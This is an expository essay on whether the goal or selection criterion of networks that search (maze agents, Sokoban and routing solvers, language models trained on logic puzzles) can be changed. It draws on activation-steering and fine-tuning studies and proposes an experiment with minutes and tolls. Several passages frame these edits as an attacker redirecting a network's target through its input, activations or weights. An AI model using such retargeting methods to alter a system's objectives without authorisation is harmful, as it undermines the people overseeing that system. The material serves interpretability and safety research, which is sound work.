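Changing the end node in a path-finder's prompt changes its destination, as its designers intended, but not its criterion. The same is true of networks that take images as input. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) tested solvers that receive a maze as a colour image and return a black-and-white image of the path from start to end. An answer counted as correct only if it was a valid path of minimal length. Moving the end point in the image changes the target, but no part of the image represents "minimal length", so editing the image can't replace that rule.

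An attacker who just wants the search to end at a particular square therefore only needs to control the input. The other methods matter to someone who can't control the input or wants a different kind of path.

### Editing a maze network's activations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to move a network's target by intervening inside the network. It used one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese. During this agent's training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze, and the reward for reaching it was 10. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and it takes an image of the maze as input.

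Mini and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,000 new mazes where the path to the cheese forks from the path to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict the outcome in 82.4% of mazes from three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the prediction even after they controlled for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the agent gets the reward. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

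About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels that track the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. A new location doesn't always call for a different move at the fork, so the swap didn't necessarily fail in the other 60%. But the move sometimes changed even when the location was the same, so the channels also carry something besides the location of the cheese.

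The researchers then set a single number in one channel to +5.5 at a place of their choice. This changed one activation out of 32,768, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, took the probability of each move on the direct path to a chosen square, and calculated the geometric mean

*P* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *pₜ*)^(1/*t*),

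where *t* is the number of steps. Averaged over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, *P* was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit to all 11. These aren't success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk straight to the square in only 1.3% of attempts, and at 0.695 it would do so in 2.6%. It would arrive more often than that, because a pause or a step back lowers these figures but needn't stop it from getting there.

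The edits worked worst in larger mazes and for squares far from the path between the bottom left, where the agent starts, and the top right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also track cheese outside the 11 channels.

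Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the agent pursued each goal. They recorded the agent's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect.

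Changing the balance between two goals is closer to changing a criterion than moving a target is. But a simpler explanation may be that both edits act like changes to the picture and leave the agent's rule for choosing between cheese and corner as it was. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the corner vector came from comparing a maze with an open path to the far corner and the same maze without one.

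The experiment also doesn't show that anyone can redirect a search. Wentworth had proposed giving an existing search a new goal. Mini and colleagues gave a new target location to an agent that may simply react to where the cheese appears to be. They didn't show that the network compares routes, and these mazes have no loops, so only one route leads to each square.

### Later attempts to steer from inside

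The evidence of planning is better for the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues edited to make it follow a longer route. But they marked that route in the network's activations on each Sokoban level, so they overrode its choice of route without changing how it chooses.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied agents that receive a goal and learn a representation, a list of numbers, for each place they can visit. These agents head for the nearest region whose representation resembles the goal's, even when a shorter path leads directly to the goal. When the researchers gave a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it went on to reach the real goal. The change added a second target, but the agent still followed its old rule of going where the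 representation resembles the goal's.

The same kind of edit worked less well on a large language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid. The researchers moved the agent or the goal, recorded the model's activations, and copied them into the original run. They concluded that probes can read the positions from the activations, but that edits to a single layer don't easily steer the model. In a control where the edit should have left the best move unchanged, it did so in all 144 cases, but an edit with no effect would also pass.

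*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) comes closest to testing a change of criterion. A small network learns to walk from a start square to a goal that it can reach by two routes. Training rewards only reaching the goal, and the researchers introduce a preference for one route afterwards. Several of the methods they compare add an offset to the network's activations without changing its weights. Some calculate the offset from the difference between successful runs on the two routes, while the paper's own method calculates it from a single gradient update. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tune the weights with three updates on the same batch of data.

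A preference between two routes to the same goal is a selection criterion, but a very narrow one, because "take the upper route on this map" doesn't apply to a new map the way "fewest edges" does. A network that is only given one map also has little need to search, because it can store a move for each square.

Editing activations and editing weights can amount to the same thing. Suppose the next layer of a network multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W* and adds a constant *b*. If someone always adds the same offset *δ* to *h*, the layer computes

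*W*(*h* + *δ*) + *b* = *Wh* + (*b* + *Wδ*).

Changing the constant from *b* to *b* + *Wδ* has exactly the same effect as adding the offset *δ*. Anyone who finds an offset that works and can save a copy of the network can therefore make the change permanent.

### Training a solver for a new criterion

Someone who has the weights can also continue training on different answers. For networks that plan tours, the criterion itself can change from one problem to another. *Boosting Cross-problem Generalization in Diffusion-Based Neural Combinatorial Solver via Inference Time Adaptation* (2025) defines three such problems. In the travelling salesman problem, the best tour is the shortest one that visits every city. In the prize-collecting version, the best tour has the lowest total of length and penalties for skipped cities, and the prizes from the visited cities must exceed a threshold. In the orienteering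 problem, the best tour collects the most prizes within a length limit.

For example, suppose a depot is 1 kilometre from city A and 5 from city B, and the two cities are 5 kilometres apart. The shortest tour of both cities is 11 kilometres. If the penalty for skipping B is 3 and A's prize alone meets the threshold, the best prize-collecting tour goes to A and back, and its length plus the penalty is 2 + 3 = 5. With a length limit of 4 kilometres, the best orienteering tour also visits only A, because a round trip to B is 10 kilometres.

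*Cross-Problem Learning for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (2024) proposes training a transformer on the travelling salesman problem, then fine-tuning separate modules for two other routing problems. The reasoning is that all three problems depend on the cities' locations and the distances between them, so a network can reuse what it has learned about locations. The new criterion comes with new modules, so even if this method saves a lot of training, it doesn't show that the criterion in the original transformer can be replaced. It also doesn't show that the original transformer searches.

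The maze solvers that read images were trained on mazes without loops, where only one path leads to the end, so they never had to prefer a short path to a long one. They failed on mazes with loops, but retraining them with even a tiny fraction of such mazes greatly improved their performance. The researchers suspect that the retrained networks use a different algorithm, but they couldn't identify it. The base objective was the shortest path throughout, but only the retrained networks had seen mazes where path length mattered. A few examples may therefore be enough to set a criterion that earlier training left open, though changing one that training had already set could take many more.

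### An experiment with minutes and tolls

Researchers can measure how hard it is to change a learned objective by comparing further training with training from scratch. Suppose every edge of a graph has a time in minutes and a toll, with both numbers taken from the same range. Researchers train one network to find the quickest route, then continue training it to find the cheapest. They train a second network from scratch to find the cheapest route, and record how many graphs it takes each network to reach, say, 95% accuracy on that task.

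The two tasks are equally hard because they differ only in which number matters. Switching from the shortest path to the longest would be a worse test. No known method finds the longest path efficiently in every graph, so a failure might only reflect the new problem's difficulty.

If the fine-tuned network needs 1,000 graphs and the new one needs a million, the criterion is easy to change. If both need about a million, the earlier training hasn't helped. Part of any reduction would come from having already learned to process a list of edges. To measure that part, researchers could first train a third network to answer another question about the same graphs, such as which node has the most edges, and then train it to find the cheapest routes. The quickest route should differ from the cheapest in every test graph, because otherwise a network that still followed the old criterion would get some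 of them right.

Changing the target with little fine-tuning wouldn't by itself show that the old search survived, since fine-tuning might create a new one beside it. Researchers would have to find the components that extend routes in the original network and check, by swapping activations, whether the same components do this after fine-tuning. In the simplest case, the only change would be that an attention head that copied the minutes now copies the toll.

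### Language models trained on logic puzzles

The networks discussed so far do only one kind of task. Since early 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train general language models on puzzles, and tested whether the models improve at other tasks.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver isn't a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. Zoey must therefore be a knave and Oliver a knight. This reasoning is a small search, because the solver makes an assumption, finds a contradiction and goes back.

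They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven characters. A program gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 1.5 for a wrong one or 2 for a missing or unreadable one. It also added or subtracted 1 point depending on whether the response followed the required format. The model's average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, more than any in training, it rose from 1% to 67%.

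The model also improved by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions, although it had trained only on puzzles. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%. Its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. But some of this behavior was already present after ten of the 3,600 training steps, so the training probably strengthened habits the model already had. Xie and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and that how far the result extends to real mathematics and programming is still unknown.

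Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, compared seven kinds of puzzle as training tasks. Before training, their model averaged 44.51% on seven mathematics tests. The average rose to 44.89% after training on Sudoku alone and to 45.26% after training on whether a graph is connected. It fell to 43.95% after training on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Training on all seven kinds together gave the best result, 48.17%.

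Most of that last gain came from three of the tests, while scores on three others fell slightly. One of the three that rose was AIME24, which has only 30 problems, so the increase from 13.33% to 20% means the model solved two more. Training on a single fixed task such as Sudoku had almost no effect on mathematics, and the effect of training on a variety of tasks is uncertain.

### Whether the search itself carries over

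In a later experiment, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*) studied what a model writes as well as what it solves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of puzzle, first by having it imitate correct solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model, then by reinforcement learning. The table shows its results on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each.

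| Stage | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% |
| after imitation | 2.7% | 23% |
| after ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| after reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

Both reinforcement learning variants started from the imitation stage. Neither made the model much more reliable on a single attempt, but its few correct answers were spread across more problems. Puzzles alone may not explain the gains, because the model was also copying a general-purpose model's reasoning style during the imitation stage. On AIME25, an easier test, imitation raised the share of correct attempts from 9.4% to 27.0%, and ordinary reinforcement learning added only 2.6 percentage points.

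Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to label passages in the model's written reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model calculate and check for longer, but on the hard mathematics problems it proposed tentative answers 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. On the training puzzles, it did both at least 95% less often, while accuracy rose. The researchers think the model had learned which approach usually works on these puzzles, so trying alternatives no longer helped. Training on a few fixed tasks can thus remove search steps as well as teach them.

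The novelty bonus rewards correct answers whose reasoning the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. It restored backtracking to its earlier level. On the 16 problems that only the model trained with this bonus solved, the typical patterns of giving up one approach and trying another appeared in 3 of 24 successful attempts and 8 of 488 failed ones. These numbers are small, and most successful attempts didn't contain the patterns. The researchers describe the analysis as diagnostic, not as proof of what caused each solution. The labels are also based only on the written text, and networks trained on maze traces can write a search unrelated to their answer.

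### Evidence that training draws on existing knowledge

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain. Puzzle training did not help most with other puzzles, though it should have if it taught a general skill in search. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

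| Training | Mathematics | Science | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| knights and knaves | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training the model on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved its performance in mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did, but hardly improved its performance on other puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics and few puzzles in pretraining, so any reinforcement learning brings out its mathematical knowledge.

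The model's score on the science test rose from 8.1% to 21.5% after training on knights and knaves puzzles. Each question on the test has four answer choices, so guessing would score 25%. Since both scores are below that, the whole gain could come from the model more often finishing with an answer that the grader could read.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly reports that training in other domains improved mathematics, programming and science but helped little with logic, and that it helped less on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), puzzle training often helped with mathematics, but training on a single puzzle dataset often lowered programming scores.

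Other results give more support for transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training on logic tasks improved reasoning about graphs by 9.1% and that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the model stayed poor at the games. *ReSyn* (2026) trained models on a wide range of automatically generated tasks and reported relative gains of 14% and 27% on two broad reasoning tests. These gains do not show that a model reused one search procedure, since better calculation or more careful checking would also raise the scores.

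### When the prompt supplies the criterion

A language model gets its search target from the user's prompt, so the puzzles it trained on don't fix that target. Suppose training strengthens the habit of proposing an answer, checking it against the stated conditions and going back if the check fails. The same habit works for a knights and knaves puzzle, where the conditions are the characters' statements, and for a request for the route with the lowest toll, where they are the roads and their tolls.

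A language model prompted to find a path works like the program `find_path(graph, start, end, cost)`, where the user supplies the `cost` rule. A single-task path-finder has no such input. The user can therefore change both the instance target and the selection criterion through the input, without anyone editing the activations or weights. A language model's domain also isn't narrow, so the safety argument for a small path-finder doesn't apply to it, even if all its recent training was on path-finding.

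The model may not always follow the criterion in the prompt. After long training on "fewest edges", it might keep minimizing edges when a user asks for the lowest toll. Researchers could test this by asking for the lowest-toll route before and after such training, on graphs where that route doesn't have the fewest edges. If the model got worse at finding it, the narrow training would have made its criterion partly fixed again.

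### What would show that a criterion cannot be changed

None of these studies has replaced the selection criterion of a network that researchers had shown to search, but that doesn't mean it can't be done. Failed edits are weak evidence that it's impossible, because they may only reflect how little the researchers knew about the network. For instance, edits to a single layer didn't easily steer GPT-OSS-20B, but anyone can give a language model a new goal in its prompt.

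Anyone who can write to a network's weights can change its criterion by replacing them all with the weights of a network trained for another criterion. To be worth testing, a claim that the criterion can't be changed therefore has to specify what access someone has and how much effort they can spend. One such claim is that fine-tuning to a new criterion takes as much data as training from scratch. The experiment with minutes and tolls would test this.

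If a network's activations lack the information a new target requires, applying the same edit to them for every prompt cannot make the network optimize for that target. Suppose a path-finder ignores tolls, so that two prompts with the same edges but different tolls produce the same activations *z* after some layer. A fixed edit *g* at that layer turns both into *g*(*z*), so the network gives the same answer to both prompts, even if their cheapest routes differ. No fixed edit at that layer or later can make the network choose by toll. But an attacker who reads the prompt can work out the cheapest route with another program and write it into the activations.

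If the information is present, researchers need a comparison that shows their methods work. They could train a second path-finder to follow either of two criteria, depending on a word in the prompt, so its criterion can certainly change. If their edits switch the criterion in this network without that word, but fail in single-task networks of several sizes and from several training runs, the failure is probably due to how the single-task networks work.

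Knowing the mechanism would help explain such a failure. The Sokoban network seems to select short paths partly because they connect first. If so, it has no separate rule about length to replace. To make it select lower-cost paths, researchers would have to make each path grow at a speed that depends on its cost.
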